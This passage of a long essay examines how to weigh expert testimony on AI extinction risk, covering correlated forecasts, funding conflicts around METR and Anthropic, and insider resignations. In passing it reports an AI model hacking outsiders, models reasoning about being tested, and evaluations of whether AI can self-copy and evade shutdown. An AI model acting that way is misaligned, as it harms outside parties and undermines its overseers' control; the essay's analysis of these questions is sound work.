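Coady recognises that danger and discusses what economists call an information cascade. Suppose the first two researchers to speak say that AI is dangerous. A third has weak evidence that it isn't, but reasonably decides that two opinions outweigh it and agrees with them. A fourth hears three people agree and does the same. Many more researchers can reasonably join them, and the agreement can still rest only on the evidence of the first two. Goldman's warning is therefore safer to follow for large groups whose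 members talk to each other, while Coady's point matters more when a few well-informed people have each chosen carefully whom to trust.

### How many opinions a group is worth

Statisticians can put a number on the lost information. If every expert's error is typically the same size, and every pair of errors has the same correlation r, the average of n experts is as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

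effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

If r is 0, the errors are unrelated and 59 people count as 59. If r is 1, they all make the same mistake and count as one. For values in between, the number drops surprisingly fast. When r = 0.5,

59 ÷ (1 + 58 × 0.5) ≈ 2

and when r = 0.2, the 59 count as about 4.7. Adding more people of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ r. With r = 0.2, even the 1,321 researchers who answered the 2023 question would count as only about five.

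Nobody can measure r for predictions of extinction, since that would require knowing how wrong each expert is. The 59 answers from summit attendees had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. With that much individual variation, r = 0.2 would mean that the attendees also shared an error with a standard deviation of about 12 points, and r = 0.5 would mean one of about 24 points. A shared error of 12 points is plausible because the attendees move in the same circles and some answered after reading essays that the organisers had circulated. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, so they weren't just copying each other, but they could still share an error despite disagreeing that widely.

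AI researchers in general may share errors too. In the 2022 tournament, both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI's test scores. A listener therefore gains more from consulting a different kind of expert than more experts of the same kind. If r is 0.5 within each of two groups of 59 and the groups' errors are unrelated, the two groups together count as about four people, while 118 people from one group still count as about two.

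Language models are an extreme example of agreement without independence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' question. The median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human experts. The researchers warn that the models probably echo their training data, which includes published polls of experts. A speaker who cites the models as confirmation of the human survey may therefore be counting that survey twice.

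The Delphi study has a milder version of the same problem. Showing the specialists each other's answers helps clear up misunderstandings, and a good argument from one can correct the rest. But by the third round, each answer may have been influenced by the others, so Saeri and colleagues' 272 specialists provide fewer than 272 independent opinions.

### Hinton's two figures

The same double counting can happen with a single speaker. In a question-and-answer session with METR in June 2024, Hinton said he actually thought the existential threat was greater than 50%. He gave 10–20% in public because other people he knew thought the threat was lower, and he wanted to take their opinions into account.

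This is a sensible thing for Hinton to do, because somebody who learns that well-informed colleagues disagree has reason to doubt his own view. It causes trouble when a listener combines his public figure with theirs. Suppose that Hinton privately thinks 50% and two colleagues each think 5%. The average of the three views is 20%. If Hinton adjusts his figure to that average and says 20%, while his colleagues go on saying 5%, a listener who averages the public figures gets

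(20% + 5% + 5%) ÷ 3 = 10%

The listener has counted the colleagues twice, once in their own answers and again in Hinton's, and this has halved the estimate. If all three experts adjusted, each would say 20%. The average would then be right, but the listener would see three identical answers and could not tell how far apart the experts had started.

The error can also go the other way, when a sceptic privately thinks 0.1% but says 2% out of respect for worried colleagues. The adjusted figure is better for a listener who hears only one expert, because it draws on more people's knowledge, but anyone combining several experts' estimates needs the figure each expert reached before allowing for the others' views. Interviewers rarely ask whether a speaker has made this adjustment.

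### Why discussion did not settle it

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether experts disagree about AI risk because they haven't heard each other's arguments, as Field suspected of those who dismiss the danger. It brought together 22 people, in a concerned group of specialists and a sceptical group made up mostly of superforecasters, and they spent weeks reading and answering each other's arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports that neither group moved much towards the other. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

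A probability of 20% is odds of 1:4, and 0.12% is odds of about 1:832, so a sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208 to reach the concerned group's view. Averaging the two positions doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the result depends on the method. The average of the two probabilities is about 10%, but the geometric mean of the odds, another common way to combine forecasts, gives about 1.7%.

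The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer could be expected to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between the groups by only about one point. The two sides largely agreed about the near future but disagreed about the longer term. The sceptics expected very powerful AI to take longer to arrive and people to adapt as it arrived. They also thought that a claim as extraordinary as human extinction needed stronger evidence. The concerned group expected faster change and doubted that people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves.

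The groups' estimates were much closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and counted a major fall in population or very low well-being as well as extinction. The median was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics. So a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% this century may still see a substantial chance that AI will eventually go badly wrong, and a listener will learn this only by asking about a longer period and a wider range of harms.

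## Allowing for money and institutional interests

Experts who read the same essays can share an error, and so can experts who take money from the same people. Nearly everyone who speaks about AI risk has some stake in it, so it is more useful to estimate how strongly, and in which direction, each speaker's stake might bias them than to dismiss everyone with a conflict of interest.

### What each speaker could gain or lose

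| Speaker | Stake | Usual push | Possible push the other way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company executive | Shares, sales, freedom from regulation | Reassure | Warnings can advertise a product's power or bring rules that hurt rivals |
| Employee with shares | Savings, job, friendships at work | Reassure people about the employer | Warn about competitors |
| Professor | Grants, fees, public attention | Towards the funder's view | Tenure makes dissent cheaper |
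| Investor | Value of holdings | Reassure | Warn, if restrictions would protect the companies they own |
| Director of a safety non-profit | Donations, staff jobs, the mission | Warn | Go easy on companies whose staff may become donors |
| Director of an industry-backed non-profit | The same | Reassure | Warn about foreign competitors |

Founders of AI companies have the most money at stake. Forbes estimated that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders held about 1.8% of the company, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* All seven have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. At the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, 1.8% was worth $6.8 billion, so a founder who kept the pledge would still have about $1.4 billion. The pledge reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

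Employees have smaller stakes of the same kind. That February, Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of their shares. An employee who argued in public that the company should stop building more powerful models would be arguing against their own financial interest. About half the staff take part in a scheme that matches donations of shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, so some of their gains will go to causes they choose.

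A professor's salary seldom depends on what AI turns out to do, but fees and grants can. Examples include Russell's court fee and a $10 million grant to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic grant-maker, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation. A mathematician who joins the institute will know what its main funder worries about, though they needn't say anything false.

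Non-profit directors can have financial reasons to lean either way on AI risk, so a listener learns more from the list of donors than from the job title. The head of a group founded to prevent an AI catastrophe would struggle to raise money after announcing that a catastrophe was unlikely. Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, would have as much trouble with his backers if he announced that one was likely, because the AI industry's political fund set up his organisation.

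Reputation and conviction affect all these people. Someone who has warned of catastrophe for ten years would look foolish if they changed their mind, and so would someone who has mocked the warnings for as long. Convictions can also come from the job. Alexander Berger, now Coefficient Giving's chief executive, was a bit sceptical of its interest in AI when he joined more than a decade ago, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He now thinks its early bets on AI safety look prescient. AI's progress may have persuaded him, or a decade among colleagues who feared AI may have, and he may not be able to tell which.

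### What medicine has measured

Nobody has measured how much such stakes distort statements about AI. Medical researchers could measure something similar because most reports of clinical trials list who paid and many trials test comparable treatments. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes the largest summary, a 2017 review by Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. The review combined 75 studies that had compared more than 8,000 trials, and its results were similar to those of earlier reviews.

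*Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* reports that the 2012 edition found a relative risk of 1.32, meaning that industry-funded studies reported a positive outcome 1.32 times as often as other studies. If half of the independent trials of some treatment favoured it, about 66% of the industry-funded ones would. Even then, independent researchers would also have got roughly three-quarters of the industry's favourable results (1 ÷ 1.32 ≈ 76%).

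The reviewers did not find that industry trials were generally worse designed. One possible explanation was that the trials' authors drew conclusions the data didn't justify. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* adds that sponsored studies were less likely to find harms, although the 2017 figures on harms were too uncertain to confirm this.

A more recent analysis, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, reports that results favoured the sponsor's treatment in 279 of 303 trials funded only by industry (92.1%) and in 85 of 106 with mixed funding (80.1%). Some of that gap may not be due to bias, because companies prefer to pay for large trials of drugs they already have good reason to think will work.

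The effect doesn't show up everywhere. Of 11 studies of surgical research, five found a link between industry money and positive results, and six didn't. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, a review of infant formula trials, also found no significant link. But 32 of its 40 industry-funded trials had positive conclusions (80%), compared with 7 of its 11 non-industry trials (64%). The ratio of those percentages is 1.26, close to Cochrane's figure. The review is a poor counterexample because, with only 11 non-industry trials, a gap of that size could hardly have been distinguished from chance.

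Belief in a good cause can also distort reporting, even when nobody is paid to exaggerate. In 2010 the obesity researchers Mark Cope and David Allison introduced the term "white hat bias" for distorting information to serve ends that people consider righteous. They examined how later papers cited two studies of sugary drinks, neither of which had found a clear effect on children's average body-mass index. Most of the papers made the case against the drinks sound stronger than the studies had. The writers presumably thought they were protecting children. The director of a safety non-profit could exaggerate for a similar reason, and so could someone who believes that AI will cure diseases and that frightened regulators will delay the cures.

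Listeners cannot simply apply Cochrane's figure of 1.32 to people who speak about AI. Clinical trials have protocols, statistical rules and patients who either recover or don't. Forecasts of extinction rest almost entirely on interpretation, which is where sponsored medical research seems to go wrong, so the distortion in AI may well be larger. It is also harder to correct for, because a drug company wants its drug to succeed, but people still disagree about whether an AI company gains more from frightening the public or from calming it.

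### What a stake does to the likelihood ratio

Suppose that the director of a safety non-profit would warn the public with probability 0.95 if the danger were serious and 0.80 if it were small. (These figures, like the others in this part, are invented.) The likelihood ratio of her warning is

0.95 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.19

A listener who had put the chance of serious danger at 10% should now put it at about 12%. Warning people is her job, and she would probably have done it anyway. Her reassurance would be a different matter, because she would give it with probability 0.05 if the danger were serious and 0.20 if it were small:

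0.05 ÷ 0.20 = 0.25

The same listener should then go from 10% to less than 3%.

When a company executive has the opposite stake, his warning is stronger evidence than his reassurance. Suppose he would reassure the public with probability 0.80 if the danger were serious and 0.95 if it were small. His reassurance then has a ratio of 0.80 ÷ 0.95 = 0.84 and lowers the listener's estimate only from 10% to about 9%. His warning has a ratio of 0.20 ÷ 0.05 = 4 and raises the estimate from 10% to about 31%. This assumes that he has nothing to gain from warning people, which many critics of AI companies deny.

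However strong the director's stake, her warning is still some evidence of danger, with a likelihood ratio above 1, as long as she is even slightly more likely to warn when the danger is serious than when it isn't. People who conclude that AI must be harmless because a speaker and her donors are all alarmed have overcorrected for her interests.

In practice a listener won't know how biased the director is. Suppose she is equally likely to be the committed campaigner above or as candid as the earlier scientist, who would warn with probability 0.6 if the danger were serious and 0.2 if it were small. Averaged over the two possibilities, the probability of a warning is 0.775 under serious danger and 0.5 under small danger, a ratio of 1.55. That is closer to the campaigner's 1.19 than to the candid scientist's 3, because campaigners warn more often and so a warning makes it more likely that she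 is one.

Money can weaken testimony as evidence without changing anybody's mind. If a donor supports only people who already think the danger is serious, they may all be sincere, but the donor could have found them whether the danger was large or small. Five independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.19, would have a combined ratio of about 2.4. If one donor chose all five speakers for their views, the combined ratio is probably much closer to 1.19.

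These discounts apply to testimony, where the listener takes the speaker's word, but not to an argument the listener can check. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to reject a claim just because of where it came from. Cope and Allison, for example, had declared funding from food and drink companies, which had an obvious interest in hearing that critics of sugary drinks exaggerate. That is a good reason not to take their word for it. But anyone can read the two studies and the papers that cited them, and the funding doesn't affect whether the citations are misleading.

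### The fight over who pays for warnings

Since 2025, each side of the AI debate has accused the other of speaking for its funders. People who think the danger is exaggerated usually point to Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, launched it with his wife, Cari Tuna. Smith reports that their fortune supplied most of the $7 billion it has given away, much of which went to causes such as global health.

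Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. No other donor gave close to as much in 2025, but Coefficient Giving's exact share of the field's funding is unknown because there is no audited total. The money includes $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for research on how to make AI pursue its makers' goals, and a three-year, $68 million renewal for Epoch AI. Epoch AI lists the payments on its website, including $22.7 million in October 2026.

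Much of the best-known evidence about AI forecasts therefore has the same funder. Open Philanthropy also supported the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. But the tournament produced the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, which sceptics like to quote, and Ege Erdil, who thinks human-level AI is decades away, used to work at Epoch AI. The donor evidently doesn't dictate the answers. It may still influence which questions people study, since researchers who want to survey experts about extinction know it might fund them.

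Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology and culture, estimated that a small circle of donors had spent more than $1 billion on efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI (Fortune, 2025). Besides Moskovitz, she named Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the exchange FTX. She has since put the total at $2.879 billion. These totals include lobbying and publicity, such as campaigns for a ban, but also training, forecasting and laboratory research, such as tests of whether a model accepts shutdown. They are therefore fair evidence of how much a few donors care about the subject but a poor measure of what those donors spend on persuading the public.

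David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, used her work in November 2025 to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured. The payments are real, but Sacks inferred their effect on public opinion. At the end of that year only about 0.6% of Americans named technology as the country's most important problem, so if the donors had been trying to cause a panic, they had got very little for their money. (People can distrust AI without ranking it first, of course, so this doesn't fully answer him.)

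The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, gave far larger figures in a later report. According to Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, the group claimed that a network centred on Coefficient Giving had already spent $5.9 billion and had another $37.8 billion in public pledges. The $37.8 billion matches Transformer's estimate of the combined value of the Anthropic founders' pledges at the February valuation. If the figure came from there, the group counted pledges to charity as pledges to fund warnings about AI, though nobody knows yet how much of the money will go to AI safety. The $5.9 billion is hard to reconcile with Coefficient Giving's own accounts, in which AI safety spending totals about $1.5 billion for 2024 to 2026, even if it meets this year's target.

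The people making these accusations have financial interests too. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of its top backers, according to Gizmodo. Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* describes how its non-profit arm, Build American AI, ran advertisements urging lawmakers to pass AI standards that would let American companies win. When Leamer complains about an "ecosystem pushing AI doomerism", he speaks for part of the industry that the warnings threaten. Sacks is a venture capitalist. Gizmodo also reported that a rival political group, which wanted stronger safety rules, expected money from Anthropic's executives and employees, so AI wealth pays for campaigning on both sides.

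### METR and the Anthropic shares

The most detailed accusation concerns METR, a non-profit evaluator. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and suggested METR. A few days later Bass (2026), a Substack author, replied on X that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll". He argues that Moskovitz's philanthropies own Anthropic shares and support the organisations that fund METR, so METR can't risk harming Anthropic. The post had nearly 5 million views when Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* covered it without checking whether it was true.

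Some links in Bass's chain are on record, and he and other critics have inferred the rest.

| Link | On record | Inferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moskovitz and Anthropic | He invested in 2021, and a non-profit vehicle has held the shares since early 2025 | They are worth $7.7 billion and make up most of his foundation's portfolio |
| Coefficient Giving and METR | METR received $10 million from a programme at RAND that Coefficient Giving had funded | RAND got the money on the understanding that METR would receive it |
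| AI companies and METR | Companies give METR free use of their models | The gift makes METR lenient |
| Personal ties | Coefficient Giving's former chief executive works at Anthropic and is married to its president | Such ties influence METR's findings |

The $7.7 billion is 0.8% of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May. Forbes put the donated holding at up to 0.8% of the company, so it may have been worth less. The latest tax filing of Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, shows $10.1 billion in assets and doesn't mention Anthropic by name.

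Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in the foundation, with "no personal benefit" to him. Tuna had said earlier that they moved the stake partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest", according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. Moving the shares to a charity answers a charge of greed, but not Bass's charge that the grant recipients gain when the shares rise. Berger replied that the shares had not gone to Coefficient Giving itself. A month later the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announced a pledge that shows Coefficient Giving has some AI investments of its own, though not necessarily in Anthropic.

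METR says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones. The second rule is stricter than the policy METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once described, which allowed gifts from individual employees, except senior decision-makers, as long as they came to less than half of METR's funding. METR raised $71 million in six months, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026), so the $10 million from RAND would be about a seventh of that. Bass's "payroll" is an exaggeration. But METR also thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) notes that the fund gets part of its money from Tallinn, another Anthropic investor. Even if METR refused all money connected with Moskovitz, it would still have a donor with an interest in Anthropic's success.

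Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes a better case than Bass. He quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. He argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has only about 35 employees and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. A listener can assess these last two points without trusting Gyges. He also admits that he can't prove his suspicion about the RAND grant, which makes the rest of his account easier to trust.

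It is less clear than either side suggests how these interests should affect a listener's view of METR. Many of METR's donors fear AI, which would push it towards alarming findings. Its friendships and its need for access would push it towards findings that Anthropic likes. Bass accuses it of both biases. When METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in the autumn, it questioned the methods but agreed that the risk was low, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Bass could explain the criticism as scaremongering and the agreement as protection for the shares, but he could explain any result this way, so the review doesn't support his accusations. A listener who can't tell which pressure is stronger can't correct for them, and will do better to rely on METR's published measurements than on its overall verdicts.

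### Whether companies profit from warnings of doom

Ough describes critics' view that Anthropic and OpenAI gain from frightening people, because talk of world-changing power excites investors and public fear leads to regulation so expensive that only established companies can afford to comply. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, used the phrase "psy op" in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning. Albergotti (2025) reports in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Sacks had already accused Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it.

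If warnings of extinction helped sell AI, more of the executives who profit from it would give them. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training large models, told the New Yorker in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and in 2018 Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped. Critics can reply that only a few companies would benefit from a barrier to newcomers, and that Nvidia isn't one of them because it sells chips to everyone. Financial interest could then still explain some warnings, but only those from a handful of speakers.

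In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In a September 2024 essay about AI's future, when OpenAI was very valuable, he didn't mention extinction. He may have used fear to raise money and dropped it when it became inconvenient, or he may have been sincerely worried and then come under pressure from investors or changed his mind. His early warning is still the more informative of the two statements, because he had much less money at stake when he made it.

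The laws that a company supports are easier to check than its motives. Anthropic backed SB 53, a California law that makes developers of the most powerful AI publish safety plans. The law's heaviest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so it does little to keep small competitors out. But Anthropic also drafted a bill for Congress, leaked in the autumn of 2026, that would have overridden much state law. Mowshowitz thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing.

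Amodei answered criticism of the bill with a list of decisions that had lost Anthropic money or goodwill, such as delaying a model called Mythos, supporting limits on chip exports and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that they did, though he thinks other considerations left the company little choice in several cases. Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, had made an opposing list, which includes deals for $500 billion of computing power and a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration for incidents where its model hacked outsiders. Anthropic later retreated from that letter. The company's interest had pushed it towards reassurance in the letter, as the simple account of an executive's stake would predict.

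Albergotti, who has covered technology companies for many years, thinks Clark and Amodei aren't faking their concern. Liron Shapira, a commentator who thinks AI is extremely dangerous, agrees that Anthropic's staff are sincere but calls the company hypocritical, because it builds the technology it fears and benefits from presenting safety as a problem it can work on. Both can be right, since a company can profit from a warning it sincerely believes, and the warning may still be false.

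On balance the evidence counts against the idea that executives invented the danger, and it gives some support to the narrower charge that they try to shape the rules to suit themselves. Even the narrower charge weakens their testimony. Take the executive whose warning had a ratio of 4, and suppose that warnings turn out to have some commercial value, which adds 0.10 to his chance of giving one in either case. The ratio becomes

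0.30 ÷ 0.15 = 2

A small commercial motive has halved the ratio, and the listener who began at 10% now reaches only 18% instead of 31%.

### Why disclosure is not enough

Many of the people in this dispute disclose their interests. Transformer, for example, tells readers of its article on Anthropic's wealth that Coefficient Giving is its own main funder. The disclosure is honest, but readers still have to guess how the article would have differed with another funder.

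A 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore shows how badly people judge how much to discount advice from someone with a financial interest. Volunteers estimated the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers who earned more when the estimate was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when it was high suggested about $20 if the volunteers didn't know about the incentive, and about $24 if they did. Volunteers who knew discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their final estimates averaged about $18, compared with $17 for those who didn't know. The advisers may have felt that a fair warning entitled them to exaggerate, or they may have expected the volunteers to discount whatever they said.

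Judging a jar of coins has little in common with judging AI, and an evaluator with a reputation to lose may behave better than a laboratory volunteer. Still, when a speaker discloses owning shares, listeners learn only that some correction is needed. They don't learn how large it should be or, for many speakers on AI, in which direction.

Changing who pays would help more. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and admitted when announcing the deal that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is so large that one client's fee hardly makes it dependent, but the people who run that contract may feel more dependent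 on it. Apollo Research, another evaluator, also charges the companies it tests. It refuses any payment that depends on the outcome and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. Those rules remove the most direct incentive to favor the company, but a company can still decline to hire an evaluator again.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, provides good evidence for pooled funding. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors kept reporting readings just under the legal limit. The researchers assigned auditors at random to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors passed far fewer factories that were over the limit. The researchers made all these changes together, so the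 fund alone may not explain the improvement. Inspectors of AI also have nothing as simple to measure as emissions from a smokestack.

A pool of donations would have a further problem in AI. Berger expects the planned stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to lead to about $40 billion a year in new giving, if donors spend a tenth of the money annually. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the budget for independent scrutiny of AI would then rise and fall with the value of the companies under scrutiny. Government money would avoid that, and METR already gets a little from Britain and the European Union, but governments that want their own country to lead in AI aren't neutral either.

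## Judging warnings from insiders and from people who resign

Someone who quits an AI company to warn the public has given up part of the stake that might have biased them, and has seen things that outside critics haven't. But they may believe the warning without having good grounds for it, so a listener needs to judge separately whether they believe it and whether their grounds are good.

When someone gives up money, position or standing to issue a warning, the sacrifice is mainly evidence that they believe it, because few people would give up a fortune to spread a story they think is false. But someone who is sincerely mistaken might well make the same sacrifice.

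Sincere insiders can be wrong even about their own work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in October, Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR, which was studying the company at the time, estimated that the company's overall progress had become about two times faster and treated the polls as very weak evidence. The employees had answered sincerely but with little effort, and people can do their own tasks much faster without the whole company speeding up as much.

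### How much sincerity is worth

Take the scientist from the earlier examples, who would warn the public with probability 0.6 if the danger were serious and 0.2 if it were small. Her sincere warning has a likelihood ratio of 3. Suppose that an insincere speaker, who wants attention or has something to sell, would warn half the time whatever the truth. (All these figures are invented.) If the listener thinks the speaker is equally likely to be either kind of person, the ratio is

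(0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.55 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 1.57

Now suppose that the speaker has given up a lot of money to speak, which persuades the listener that sincerity is 95% likely:

(0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.5) ÷ (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.595 ÷ 0.215 ≈ 2.77

A listener who had put the chance of serious danger at 10% should raise it to about 15% in the first case and 24% in the second. Even certainty that the speaker was sincere would raise it only to 25%. The ratio never exceeds 3, because being sincere doesn't make the speaker better informed.

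Once a listener is fairly sure that a speaker means her warning, hearing about further sacrifices is almost useless, and it's better to ask what she saw. A sincere warning deserves more weight only if the speaker has better evidence. If what she had seen gave her a 0.7 probability of warning under serious danger and only 0.1 under small danger, her sincere warning would be 7 times as likely under serious danger.

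The same reasoning applies to reassurances. If the director of a safety non-profit resigned to say that the danger was exaggerated, she would probably lose her salary and some friends, so nobody could reasonably doubt that she meant it, but she would still have to explain what had changed her mind.

### Hinton's departure from Google

Geoffrey Hinton retired from Google in 2023, at 75, so he could speak more freely. According to TRT World, he had recently changed his mind about how well AI systems can reason, and until then had thought the existential danger was far off.

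Hinton probably gave up less by leaving than a younger researcher would have. He also kept his investment in Cohere, an AI company whose chief executive, Aidan Gomez, called talk of an extinction-level event unproductive. That investment gave him a small reason to reassure people, but he warned them anyway. His willingness to raise doubts about a technology he had worked on since the 1970s is stronger evidence of his sincerity, although he said he did not regret the research.

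Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, was upset that Geoffrey Hinton hadn't spoken out during his decade of influence there. She was thinking especially of 2020, when Google ousted Timnit Gebru, who had studied the harms of large language models. Google forced Mitchell out soon afterwards. She also complained that he was skipping over discrimination and hate speech, which were already hurting people, to worry about something more distant.

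Her objection to his priorities is serious, but it has little bearing on whether machines could escape human control. His silence about extinction fits his account that he hadn't thought the danger was close, but that doesn't explain why he said so little about the harms Gebru was studying. Anyone who gives Hinton credit for leaving Google should give Gebru and Mitchell at least as much, because they lost their jobs there and he chose when to retire. Their sacrifices suggest that all three meant what they said, but don't show which danger is greater.

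### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left after four months at Anthropic, two months before his shares would have vested. He said he therefore had nothing to gain from pushing up Anthropic's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI. His resignation post on X got more than 115 million views in about a day.

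Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself. He also wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as saying that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had but felt locked in a race. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) adds that he wanted companies to coordinate more and suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities might be necessary.

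He could know some of this firsthand, because he could hear what his colleagues said and watch models reason about being tested, which he described as a daily fact of the work. He had no such direct evidence about the end of the decade, and experience with pretraining helps mostly with guesses about capabilities.

Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected that pressure to race would lead it to do so. Because this admission weakens his case against the company, it makes the rest of his testimony easier to believe. It also means he resigned over a prediction rather than something he had seen Anthropic do.

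The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade is above 10%. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He considered the extinction risk from present chatbots low. A colleague, Samuel Marks, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned.

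These replies are good evidence for Coxon's claim about what people at Anthropic believe, although three people can't speak for the whole company. They are much weaker evidence that the belief is true. The three worked in the same place, probably with similar evidence and arguments, so a listener shouldn't count them as three independent judges of the danger.

Hubinger's most useful statement is about the missing plan. He runs the research that would produce such a plan, so he should know, and he said it while his employer was preparing to sell shares to the public. Colleagues could easily have contradicted him if a plan existed, which weakens a cynic's objection that heads of safety research get bigger budgets when the problem looks unsolved. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is coming can accept everything he said about the plan and still not be worried.

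Stanciuc also observes that the two men shared a belief but drew opposite conclusions about whether to stay. So a listener can't assume that researchers who remain at an AI company think it is safe.

### Goertzel's objection

Ben Goertzel, a researcher who has spent much of his career trying to build AGI, argues in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon was a committed campaigner who entered the industry with his opinions already formed and timed his departure. Goertzel thinks the press got the story backwards by portraying Coxon as a programmer who became frightened by his own work.

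Goertzel cites Coxon's 2021 fellowship at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology", and a $20,159 scholarship that Coxon reportedly received in 2022 from Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation, under a programme for people concerned with the long-term future. He connects both to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and counts AI among the greatest dangers. He points out that 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers organisation, has advised people to take jobs at AI companies and change the companies from within. Coxon has also said he hopes to do work like that of the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*.

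Goertzel admits that he can't confirm the size of the scholarship, and a fellowship in political technology doesn't prove that its holder already feared AI. His suggestion that a network planned the publicity is a guess based on the timing. He may still be right that Coxon had made up his mind before he joined OpenAI.

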